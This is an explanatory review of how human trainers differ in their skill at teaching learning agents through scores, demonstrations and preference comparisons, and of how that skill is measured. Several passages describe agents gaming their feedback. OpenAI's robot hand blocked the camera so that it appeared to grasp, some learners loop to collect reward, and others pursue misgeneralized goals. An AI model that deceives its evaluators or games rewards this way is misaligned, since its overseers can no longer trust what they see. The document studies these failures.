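# How much human trainers differ in their ability to teach learning agents

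## What it means to train a learning agent, and to do it well

A learning agent is a computer program that acts, for example by moving a robot's arm, playing a game or writing text, and changes how it acts as it gains experience. Engineers give it something to learn from instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Very often it learns from people, called trainers, who score what it does, show it how to do a task, or say which of two attempts is better. Companies use trainers to shape the large language models behind chatbots, and robotics groups increasingly ask people with no technical background to teach robot arms and hands. Some trainers get better results than others, and the difference affects both what agents can do and what goals they end up pursuing.

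### Policies and rewards

Suppose a robot arm has to put a mug on a shelf. At each moment the arm is in some state (its camera image and the positions of its joints) and takes some action, a small movement of the wrist or fingers. The arm chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. Training an agent means changing those probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and it searches for the policy with the highest expected total. Later rewards usually count for a little less. If r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

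A programmer could give the arm a reward of 1 when the mug stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. But an arm moving at random almost never gets a mug onto a shelf, so it almost never receives a 1. Human help can greatly shorten the search. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) describe earlier work of theirs in which three minutes of human guidance saved an agent seven hours of learning in a simulated soccer game. People can also recognize a well-placed mug even if they could not write a formula for it.

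How a trainer's input changes the policy depends on the algorithm that processes it. The agent and that algorithm together make up the learner. The same input can suit one learner but be nearly useless to another.

### Evaluative feedback

The trainer can watch the arm and score what it does, either with praise and scold buttons or with a number. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines such feedback as a mapping from a piece of behaviour to a value, for instance from 1 to 10. A good trainer of the mug robot scores each movement promptly, so that the score applies to the right movement, and keeps to one standard all week, rather than punishing on Tuesday the grip she praised on Monday. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which consistent feedback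 produced useful policies and inconsistent feedback produced worse ones.

Conscientious trainers can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk home along a path without stepping in the garden. Each person responded to every possible move on a scale that ran from a mild shock to a few treats. With the responses of 36 of the 39, a dog could earn a net reward by walking up the path, cutting back through the garden to where it had started, and setting off again. A learner that maximises total reward would find this loop and keep repeating it. The same could happen with a robot arm learning to put a mug on a shelf. If its trainer praises every approach to the shelf and only mildly scolds the retreat, the arm can collect more reward by swinging back and forth than by letting go of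 the mug. The pattern was weaker when people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, but 24 of 37 still rewarded the loop.

Seventeen of the 39 trainers used praise as a comment that the dog had just done the right thing. A learner built to treat praise that way would have learned the route from the same responses. Another seventeen praised any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house. This gives a learner little reason to head for the door, whether or not it treats praise as a comment.

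Some algorithms are better suited to how people give feedback. TAMER, one of the best known, learns to predict the score the trainer would give each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, so the agent doesn't try to maximize its total score over time. Another, COACH, treats the score as a measure of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite simulations in which the success of such algorithms depended on whether the feedback matched their assumptions.

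### Demonstrations

The trainer can instead do the task while a machine records, perhaps by moving the robot's arm by hand or steering it from a distance. The recording is a list of pairs, each a state and the action the person took in it. Behavioural cloning, the most direct way to use these pairs, fits a policy that predicts the action from the state, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a photograph. This is supervised learning, which means the learner fits its predictions to known answers and needs no reward.

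Behavioural cloning has a well-known weakness called compounding error. If the cloned policy drifts two centimetres to the left of where the trainer's hand always went, no recording shows what to do from there, so the next action is a slightly worse guess and takes the arm further off. Zhang and colleagues describe one remedy, an algorithm named DAgger, in which the trainer supplies the right actions for the states that the agent itself reached.

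A good demonstrator of the mug task starts from many positions but grips the mug the same way each time and moves at an even pace. A bad one grips the handle in one recording and the rim in the next, pauses to think, or relies on the feel of the mug, which the camera does not capture.

### Preference comparisons

A trainer can also watch two attempts and say which is better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* attributes this format's popularity to the assumption that people find comparisons easier than absolute scores. But a single answer carries very little information, and no trainer could watch all the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the answers, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of behaviour people chose. The usual formula allows for noisy answers. They then train the agent by reinforcement learning on the model's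 scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons between pairs of video clips. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent went through some 70 hours of simulated practice. The system picked the pairs about which it was least certain. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. With language models, people compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips, and the rest of the procedure is much the same.

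A good trainer for the mug robot checks whether the mug stands firmly and away from the edge. A tired trainer who sometimes picks at random does limited harm, because random errors cancel out over many comparisons. A trainer who always picks the faster clip does more harm, because the reward model learns to favor speed and further comparisons from the same trainer reinforce this systematic error.

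A robot hand that OpenAI was training to grasp objects learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the human evaluators. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could estimate depth. Because this worked without better evaluators, some of what looks like poor judgement in trainers may come from not being able to see clearly what the agent is doing.

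### Doing a task, teaching it, and wanting something from it

Task skill is how well trainers can do the task themselves, such as putting a mug on a shelf. Teaching skill is how well a given learner performs after a fixed amount of one trainer's input, and researchers measure it in several ways. Zhang and colleagues compare a trainer who gives feedback to a sports coach, who can help an athlete without being able to play at the athlete's level. They cite agents that learned video games from scores people gave them and came to play better than those people. They add that the trainer's skill at giving feedback could still limit such an agent.

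Doing a task well and teaching it well are different skills, even when the trainer teaches by demonstration. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, wrote scripts that generated sets of 30 simulated demonstrations, all of which completed the task. The path, grip angle and timing were consistent in some sets, while one of these varied in others. Policies trained on the consistent sets grasped the object 87.5% of the time, but when one feature varied, the rate fell to between 2.5% and 10%. On a second task, inserting a peg, it fell from 62.5% to between 0% and 12.5%. Scripted variation might be harsher than anything a person would produce, but untrained novices did little better with a real robot. Their demonstrations all worked when Sun and colleagues replayed them, but the resulting policies picked up a prism only about 15% of the time.

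Teaching skill also depends on the learner. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices and four experts steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. The experts succeeded in 90% of trials, and the six novices who saw the same picture of the hand succeeded in 53%. The researchers then trained policies on equal numbers of successful demonstrations from each group. Within 400 time steps, the policies trained on expert demonstrations succeeded about 62% of the time, and those trained on novice demonstrations about 48%. The gap between the groups was therefore 37 points in doing the task but only about 14 in teaching it, at least when failed attempts were excluded.

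The other twelve novices saw the hand as a set of dots, and for six of them the display emphasised only the thumb and index finger. These six produced the weakest of the three novice sets of demonstrations for a policy that observed the scene as a cloud of points in space (46.3%). The same demonstrations were the strongest of the three, by one percentage point, for a policy that observed the dots (57.3%). Each set came from only six people, so the ranking is fragile, but it changed with the learner while the trainers and their demonstrations stayed the same.

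Trainers also differ in what they want the agent to do. One stores mugs upside down to keep out the dust, and another wants them the right way up. If both teach well, they get two different robots, and neither has failed as a teacher. This hardly matters for mugs, but it may matter more than anything else about the trainers when a language model answers questions about medicine or politics. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper on teaching human values to AI systems by asking people questions, also separates skill from preference: people may differ greatly in how well they answer, and they will go on disagreeing even when they answer well. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. A trainer who keeps rejecting upside-down mugs may have misread the instructions or may simply dislike mugs stored that way, and a company that grades trainers by their agreement with the majority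 will mark the trainer down in either case.

### Incompetent agents and misaligned ones

A badly trained robot may drop a mug, or it may skillfully do something its trainers didn't intend. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, moved between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A misaligned agent competently pursues a goal other than the one people meant it to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of failure in situations unlike an agent's training: some agents fail to do anything sensible, while others keep their abilities and pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the second kind requires the agent to have been capable of achieving the intended goal. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability.

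*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that needed keys to open boxes. In a new environment, it kept skilfully collecting keys even though most were no longer useful. The distinction between incompetence and misalignment matters in practice because the usual remedy for incompetence can make misalignment worse. For example, finer motor control helps a robot that drops mugs, but it makes a robot that has learned to fool the camera better at fooling it.

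Usage of "misalignment" varies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reserves the term for systems that knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent, and counts harm caused unknowingly as a mistake. The robot hand is probably not misaligned by that standard, since nothing suggests it knew it was misleading anyone. The broader sense is more useful for studying trainers, because the evidence there is nearly always about what an agent does.

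In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure something close to this distinction. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. In the 2025 models they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model reasoned or acted. However, bias is not quite the same as misalignment, since a robot arm with a crooked camera can miss the shelf on the left every time without having that as its goal.

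### Skill, wants and luck

When two trainers end up with robots of different quality, one may have taught better, the two may have wanted different things, or the difference may be due to chance. The role of chance is easy to underestimate. In the simulations by Sun and colleagues, four policies trained on equally consistent demonstrations still varied by about ten percentage points in grasping, roughly what one would expect from testing each policy only ten times.

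*I3L* (2026) shows how hard it can be to explain a difference between trainers. Three operators with different amounts of experience taught a robot to hang up a mug by taking over when it went wrong. At the start, one operator's share of intervention was 34.6%, while the other two's was about 16%. That operator may have taught less well, had a stricter idea of what counts as going wrong, or had an unlucky batch of 25 attempts, but three operators are too few to tell which.

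One question is how much trainers differ in teaching skill, apart from luck and differences in what they want. In 2021, Taylor and colleagues still listed as an open problem how a trainer's own proficiency at a task affects their advice. Another question is what causes the differences, and whether effective trainers do something others could learn. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises similar questions about people who judge arguments between AI systems: how good they are without training, whether good judges can be identified without biasing the selection, and whether practice helps. The hardest question is probably how the differences affect an agent's values: whose wants it adopts when its trainers disagree, and whether weak trainers leave it merely clumsy or competent at the wrong thing.

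## How differences in teaching skill are measured

Roboticists have long tested how well robots learn from demonstrations, but they paid much less attention to how well people give them. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019; journal version 2020), Sena and Howard proposed a way to measure how well people demonstrate. Howard later worked with Sun and Zhu to compare consistent and inconsistent demonstrations.

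### Task, demonstrations, behaviour and belief

One of Sena and Howard's examples is a nursery robot that has to pick plants out of a tray and drop them in a bin. The task space, B, contains all the acceptable paths the robot should be able to follow to every plant and on to the bin. No trainer can show all of them, so the trainer picks a small set of demonstrations, b. A learning algorithm turns these into a policy, and R is everything the robot would then do in all the conditions it might meet. The last part of the framework is the trainer's belief about R. Trainers base this belief on the few attempts they see and their existing assumptions about robots, and use it to choose the next demonstration.

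A trainer's belief about what the robot can do helps explain two common kinds of bad teaching. Trainers who overestimate the robot stop while there are still plants it can't pick, and those who underestimate it keep demonstrating on plants it can already pick. Sena and Howard call these extra demonstrations ambiguous, though "redundant" might be a better word. A third kind, the incorrect demonstration, can come from clumsiness or a slip, such as choosing one plant and then picking another.

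They then define two measures:

efficacy = |R ∩ B| / |B|

efficiency = efficacy / |b|

The bars mean the number of items in a set, and R ∩ B is the part of the task that the robot can do. If a robot can pick 80 of 100 plants after four demonstrations, its trainer has an efficacy of 0.8 and an efficiency of 0.2.

Behaviour outside the task affects neither number. A robot that has also learned to grab plants lying next to the tray scores the same as one that hasn't. Leaving out such behaviour is sensible in a nursery, but it would be a serious omission with a language model, where much of the worry is about what the model does besides the intended task.

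Efficiency only makes sense alongside efficacy, or among trainers who gave the same number of demonstrations, because a trainer can score well by stopping early. Another trainer's robot might pick 95 plants after ten demonstrations, for an efficiency of 0.095, less than half of the first trainer's. A third trainer whose robot picks only 30 plants after one demonstration would have a higher efficiency than both, at 0.3.

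### Two experiments with novices

In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm by hand through a maze about the size of a sheet of paper. The researchers then tested whether the robot could reach the goal on its own from each of 140 starting points. Everyone taught under three conditions. In one they got no feedback. In another they saw a picture after each demonstration, with the robot's successful paths in green and its failures in red. In the third they also followed rules about where to start the next demonstration. Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the picture and 14% with the picture and the rules.

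Without feedback, seven people taught reasonably well and most taught badly, typically because they gave too few demonstrations. When people saw a picture of what the robot had learned, everyone's robot came close to mastering the maze. This suggests that much of the difference between unguided trainers came from their beliefs about the robot more than from their skill in moving its arm. But each person taught only once per condition, so some of the seven may have been lucky.

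The second experiment took place at a commercial plant grower, where 36 employees, in four groups of nine, taught a larger robot to clear a tray of 100 plants in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. Mean efficiency was 12.8% in the group that got no feedback during a session, 13.9% in the group that watched the robot repeat what they had just shown it, and 15.3% in the group that could choose which plants the robot should try. It was 23.5% in the group that watched the robot try five fixed plants, at the corners and centre of the tray, after every demonstration. The employees knew plant sorting well, but those who chose their own tests did little better than those who got no feedback, so knowing the task evidently wasn't enough for them to find out what the robot had missed.

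Sena and Howard say guidance improved teaching efficiency by about 169% and 180%. These figures are ratios of guided to unguided efficiency, so the increases were roughly 70% and 80%.

Part of the gain in the second experiment may also come from how efficiency is measured. Early demonstrations usually teach a robot the most, so a group that can give only a few will look efficient. In the group that watched the five fixed tests, each attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds, so five attempts took more than two minutes and left time for at most seven demonstrations per session. This group had the best efficiency but left more of the task untaught. The researchers counted 827 plants that its robots could not pick and nobody had demonstrated, against 499 in the group without feedback. The feedback probably reduced waste, since the group that watched the tests gave only 6 redundant demonstrations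 against 54 without feedback, but giving fewer demonstrations would also lower that count.

### The best possible trainer

Machine teaching, a branch of learning theory, provides a way to measure how far trainers are from the best possible teaching, which comparing them with one another doesn't show. It looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead a known learner to a known target. The size of that set is called the teaching dimension.

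*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where numbers below it are labelled "no" and the rest "yes". To get within 0.001 of the cut-off, the learner needs about 1,000 examples if they come at random. It needs about ten if it can choose its own questions, because each answer halves the remaining range. A trainer who knows the cut-off can teach it with two examples, a "no" just below it and a "yes" just above it. The teaching dimension, which is the smallest number of examples a trainer needs, is therefore two, and a trainer who takes 20 to get the same result has used ten times the minimum.

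In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) scored people's teaching against an optimum. Twenty novices gave rewards for the movements of a small robot arm that had to reach a target. The researchers had written the true reward formula, so they knew the ideal reward for every movement. Each trainer rewarded exactly eight movements, the minimum the learner needed to estimate eight unknown numbers. The measures of teaching included the total gap between a person's rewards and the ideal ones, and how far the trained robot strayed from the ideal path.

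The two measures sometimes gave different results. Among people who had practised with guidance, both errors fell by more than 80% on the practised task. On a new task, the gap in rewards fell by 64%, but the robots' paths improved too unevenly for the difference to be statistically significant. The researchers suggest that several different policies earn the same total reward on the new task, so rewards close to the ideal do not prove that a robot is better.

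The ideal reward also depends on what someone wants from the movement. The reward formula in this experiment penalised large movements, to keep the arm smooth and prevent damage. During practice, one movement reached the target in a single large step, and its ideal reward was −100, the lowest on the scale. A novice who praised that movement would get a lower teaching score, although she may care more about speed than smoothness.

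For most real tasks, nobody can compute the optimum. In their 2026 experiments, Sun and colleagues could not compute the ideal settings of a large neural network, so they scored trainers by how often the robot succeeded. Every trainer gave 30 demonstrations, the smallest number that worked reliably in their set-up, which avoids the problem with efficiency.

### A score belongs to a trainer and a learner

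The smallest sufficient set of examples differs from one learner to the next. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) works it out separately for three standard algorithms, and Zhu and colleagues show that a perfect lesson for one learner can mislead another. In their example, a learner has to find the slope of a line through zero from a single point (x, y). It estimates the slope as xy/(x² + λ), where λ sets how strongly it pulls its estimate towards zero. Such a pull is a common safeguard against reading too much into a few examples. Suppose three trainers all want to teach a slope of 1, and each gives one point with x = 1. The formula then gives these estimates:

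| Trainer's point | Learner with λ = 0 | Learner with λ = 1 | Learner with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

Each trainer is perfect with one learner and wrong with the other two. The first trainer gives the literally correct point, and the others exaggerate to make up for a cautious learner. The trainers can therefore be ranked only for a chosen learner. Zhu and colleagues add that, in general, no single set of examples can teach several different learners perfectly, so a trainer can only aim for the best average or for the best result with the worst learner. An average over several named learners is probably the closest thing to a general score for teaching skill.

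People also adapt their teaching to the learner. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) covers 200 sessions, five per person, in which people taught a robot to recognise objects. One version of the robot forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones, and experienced users seem to have compensated by showing it more images of each object than they would have shown a better learner. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), 20 students taught two learners, one of which was designed on the assumption that the teacher chose examples on purpose. The researchers concluded that this assumption helps only when it matches how the teacher really chooses them. Such a learner would make a purposeful trainer look better but might not help a haphazard one.

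### Separating trainers from luck

Suppose 20 trainers each train one robot, and each robot gets ten test attempts. The robots succeed half the time on average, and their success rates have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 percentage points. This looks like a large difference between trainers, but two kinds of luck contribute to it: the luck of the training run and the luck of the tests. If the three influences are independent, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up:

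observed variance = trainer variance + run variance + test variance

Test variance is easy to calculate, because ten attempts by a robot that succeeds half the time are like ten tosses of a coin. For a success rate p and n attempts it is p(1 − p)/n, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.025. The square root is 0.158, so chance alone gives a standard deviation of 15.8 points even if all 20 robots are equally good. The observed variance is 0.2², or 0.04. Taking away 0.025 leaves 0.015, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12.2 points. At most that much is due to the trainers, and it still includes variation between training runs. (A slightly more exact calculation gives 12.9, because robots with success rates far from 50% vary less in testing.)

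The 12.2 points are only an estimate. If all 20 robots were equally good, a spread of 20 points or more would still occur about 5% of the time.

Training runs vary because learning algorithms use random numbers, so the same demonstrations can produce different policies, and because the same person would give somewhat different demonstrations on another day. Suppose that together these add a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 0.01. Differences between trainers then account for the remaining variance of 0.005, which is an eighth of the observed variance and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the same 20 people repeated the whole experiment, the correlation between their first and second scores would be only about 0.13. A company that kept the top five trainers based on the first round would be choosing them mostly by luck. With five runs per trainer and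 20 attempts per run, the correlation would rise to about 0.53.

Sun and colleagues' 2026 experiments include six sets of results from novices who had received no guidance, each with ten people and ten test attempts per policy. Average success was between 14% and 25%, with standard deviations from 4.8 to 14.8 points. If all the novices taught equally well, chance alone would produce standard deviations of about 11 to 14 points. In five of the six sets, the results varied less than chance would predict, perhaps because the robots' starting positions were more evenly spaced than random ones would be. The results give no sign that some unguided novices taught better than others, but they don't show that the novices were equally good either, since success rates have little room to differ when nearly everyone's robot fails most of the time. On the same two tasks, success was at least 60 points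 higher for people who received guidance, far more than chance could explain.

### What a sound study needs

A study needs many trainers to estimate precisely how much they differ. If the scores of nine trainers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the true figure could plausibly be from about 14 to 38. With 50 trainers, the range narrows to about 17 to 25.

Few studies have had enough trainers to measure how much their teaching skill differs. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), whose study *GUIDE* had 50 trainers, note that most earlier work on real-time feedback had fewer than ten, often including the system's designers. For example, *Deep TAMER* (2017) averages its results over nine trainers, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had seven people rate one simulated robot and six rate another. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental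 Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 publications on robots that learn from human feedback. They list ten pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants and five larger studies, but even the larger ones did not represent the robots' intended users.

Small samples can be enough to show that an algorithm works, but they are much less useful for showing how trainers differ, especially when the trainers designed the algorithm and know what input it needs. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-roboticists taught differently enough from roboticists to affect how well some algorithms performed. They want studies with hundreds of participants.

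Simulated trainers are cheaper but may not behave like people. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), the researchers gave the human feedback themselves, and their labels differed from a simulated trainer's 30% of the time, probably partly because the simulation rejected paths that ended just outside a target region, while people often accepted them. All trainers in a study therefore need the same explicit definition of success.

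Each trainer also needs several training runs. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) is a good example. It used brain signals associated with noticing an error as feedback, and repeated the training with five random seeds for each of twelve people. This separates chance variation in training from differences between people, but doesn't account for how a person's recordings vary from day to day. Testing each agent more times also makes the results more precise. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) tested agents on 100 episodes in two of its games, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points at a success rate of 50%. In the third, bowling, it tested them on only one game.

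The same trainers then teach other tasks and other learners. If the same people rank highest each time, they have a general teaching skill. If the ranking changes with the learner but is the same when they teach the first learner again, they are good at teaching that particular learner. If the ranking changes when they teach the first learner again, the first result was mostly luck.

Researchers have rarely tested whether the people who teach best on one occasion also teach best on another. *RoboCrowd* (2024), a project that crowdsourced robot demonstrations, found only a loose correlation between the quality of people's demonstrations in a tutorial and in later tasks. People's own ratings of how intuitive the robot was to control weren't much help either. Those who found it unintuitive gave worse demonstrations on average, but those who found it intuitive ranged from bad to good. Sun and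 colleagues brought the same 20 people back after two months to teach new tasks, and the group that had received guidance was still ahead. However, they compared only the two groups and didn't test whether the best individual teachers had remained the best.

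## People who reward and criticise agents as they act

To score an agent as it acts, a trainer only has to watch it and press a button or move a slider. But trainers mean different things by a score, or by not giving one, and learning algorithms use the same scores in different ways.

### Two uses of the same praise

TAMER turns a trainer's scores into behaviour in three steps (Knox and Stone, 2014, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*). First, it divides each score among the agent's recent actions, giving the largest shares to those the trainer was most probably reacting to. It does this because people typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they want to score (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*). The robot in that study chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would have taken 6 to 24 more actions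 before the trainer responded. Second, TAMER fits a model that predicts the trainer's scores, and third, it picks the action with the highest predicted score. It gives no weight to later scores (γ is 0), which makes sense if the trainer's score already reflects what an action will lead to.

COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues designed, doesn't predict scores. It changes the policy directly. A positive score makes the preceding action more probable, a negative score makes it less probable, and a larger score has a larger effect. COACH suits trainers whose scores follow the advantage of an action, which is defined as

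A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the expected total reward if it behaves as usual from state s onward. The advantage is positive when the action is better than what the agent normally does.

Suppose the mug robot can knock the mug against the shelf (worth 0), set it down near the edge (worth 5) or set it down well back (worth 10). While the robot nearly always knocks the mug against the shelf, V is about 0 and setting the mug near the edge has an advantage of +5, so a trainer who scores by advantage praises that placement. Once the robot nearly always sets the mug well back, V is about 10 and placing it near the edge has an advantage of −5, so she scolds the robot for it. Her praise for setting the mug well back also shrinks, from +10 at first to almost nothing once the robot does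 it nearly every time.

Fading praise does no harm with COACH, because a score of +2 still strengthens the action a little and a score of 0 changes nothing. With TAMER, it can make the robot abandon the best placement. The predicted score for that placement falls from 10 towards 2, and if the trainer last gave the placement near the edge a 5, the robot goes back to choosing the one near the edge.

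MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure with a real robot. Using TAMER and many rapid rewards, they taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was much weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the reward TAMER predicted for staying still.

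A trainer who keeps to a fixed scale has the opposite problem. If he always gives 10, 5 and 0 for the three outcomes, his scores are exactly what TAMER needs, but COACH strengthens the placement near the edge every time he gives it a 5. The robot should eventually come to prefer the better placement, since its scores are higher, but if it initially favours the edge, the session may end first. Both trainers are consistent and want the same thing, and which of them looks better depends on the algorithm.

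Real trainers seem to fall somewhere between the two. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog, which they were told was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and which behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and people scored its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average score was +9.8 for the bad dog, −18.3 for the alright dog and −10.8 for the good dog, so the dog's past clearly affected the scores. But an alright dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, and people still marked it down, perhaps because it had failed to improve twice. Scores also varied a lot among people who had watched the same dog, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points.

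In the same paper, COACH learned five robot behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned the three simpler ones and failed at the two that combined several lessons. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately reduced praise over time. The result therefore shows what COACH can do with a trainer who knows how it works, but is weak evidence of which algorithm would suit other people.

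### How untrained people give rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The teachers sent it scores between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that a score was about it. All but one succeeded, although they often used the scores in ways the algorithm wasn't built for.

On average, 69.8% of a person's scores were positive. Most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was still getting most things wrong. People also used rewards to suggest what the robot should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, so they can't have been praising anything the robot had done with it. The algorithm treated these hints as rewards for the current situation. People differed in how much they gave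 such hints. For eight of them, fewer than half of their scores about objects concerned the one the robot had just used.

A bias towards praise matters little to TAMER, which only compares the predicted scores of the actions available at one moment. It can ruin a learner that adds up future rewards, because reaching the goal ends the praise. The agent gets more reward by going in circles, as the dogs did in the experiment by Ho and colleagues. Knox and Stone call these loops "positive circuits". They note that researchers who write their own reward formulas rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9, while those who use human rewards have often chosen 0.7 or 0.75. They also found that, in simple tasks, the problem shrank or disappeared if training continued after the agent reached the goal. A designer can therefore get adequate results from apparently bad trainers without changing how they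 train.

Changing the interface can also help. *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) cites later work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people who had a separate button for encouragement used the scoring channel less to encourage the agent, and the agent learned better.

### What silence means

Some trainers give no feedback when an agent makes a mistake, and others give none when it gets something right. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presents algorithms that take this into account, and *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller account of how people behave. In these studies, people used reward and punishment buttons to teach a cartoon dog to run towards rats that appeared at the edges of a field.

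The researchers sorted training sessions by whether people responded to more than half of the dog's correct actions and more than half of its mistakes. In 125 of 227 sessions, people mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes. In 93 they responded to both, in 6 they mostly punished mistakes and ignored correct actions, and in 3 they rarely responded at all. The researchers had found many of the 105 people in these sessions through dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. Paid online workers who trained the same dog responded to both in 85% of sessions and mostly gave rewards in only 14%. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made little difference, so the mix of strategies seems to depend more on who the trainers are than on what the agent looks like.

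How much a learner can infer from silence follows from a simple probability model. Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions, stays silent after 10% of those she thinks correct, and stays silent after 90% of those she thinks wrong. Then the chance of silence is

after a correct action: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

after a wrong action: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

If a trainer is about six times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a right one, silence is good evidence of a mistake. With a trainer who has the opposite habit, silence is equally good evidence that the action was right. If a trainer is silent equally often after right and wrong actions, silence is not evidence of either.

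Loftin and colleagues tested what happens when a learner is set up for the wrong kind of trainer. They used simulated trainers with these habits in a grid world, and counted how many steps the learner took on average to identify the intended behaviour:

| How the learner treats silence | Trainer responds to both | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 47 | 153 | 191 |
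| As a sign of a mistake | 67 | 65 | usually failed |
| As a sign of a correct action | 66 | usually failed | 51 |
| Infers its meaning from the trainer's record | 44 | 69 | 76 |

A simulated trainer who mostly rewards needs 65 steps to teach a learner that takes silence as a sign of a mistake, somewhat more than the other simulated trainers need in their best cases. The same trainer usually fails if the learner takes silence as a sign of a correct action. These simulations favour the algorithms because the trainers followed the same probability model as the learners. In a study of real people, nearly all of whom had some experience of training dogs, the learner that inferred the meaning of silence still reached a perfect policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the one that ignored silence.

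Telling trainers how an agent will interpret silence may not change what they mean by it. Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 people to judge moves in videos of the game Pac-Man, and on average they stayed silent about 30% of the time. The researchers then told half of them that the agent would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take it as disapproval. Treating silence as approval worked better in both groups. However, the play in the videos was better than random, and an agent that took every move in them as good also did better than one that took every move as bad. The result may have more to do with those videos than with what people mean by silence.

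### Feedback changes as the agent does

Trainers also change how often they give feedback during a session. In the baking study by Thomaz and colleagues, people gave 0.77 scores per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. In interviews, they said they had realised their scores were helping. Other studies, cited by MacGlashan and colleagues, found that trainers gave less feedback as training went on. This could be because they got tired, or because the agent had already learned the task and no longer seemed to need praise.

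People less often change what they respond to. In the first of the two volunteer studies by Loftin and colleagues, people kept to one strategy in 84.7% of sessions. In 6.9% they started by ignoring mistakes and later punished them, and one person explained that by then the dog had "learned" what was correct. If a learner had inferred early on that silence meant a mistake, that inference would no longer hold. Knox and Stone suggest giving recent scores more weight because trainers' standards shift. This helps when a trainer has changed her mind, but it makes TAMER more vulnerable when she is only giving less praise over time.

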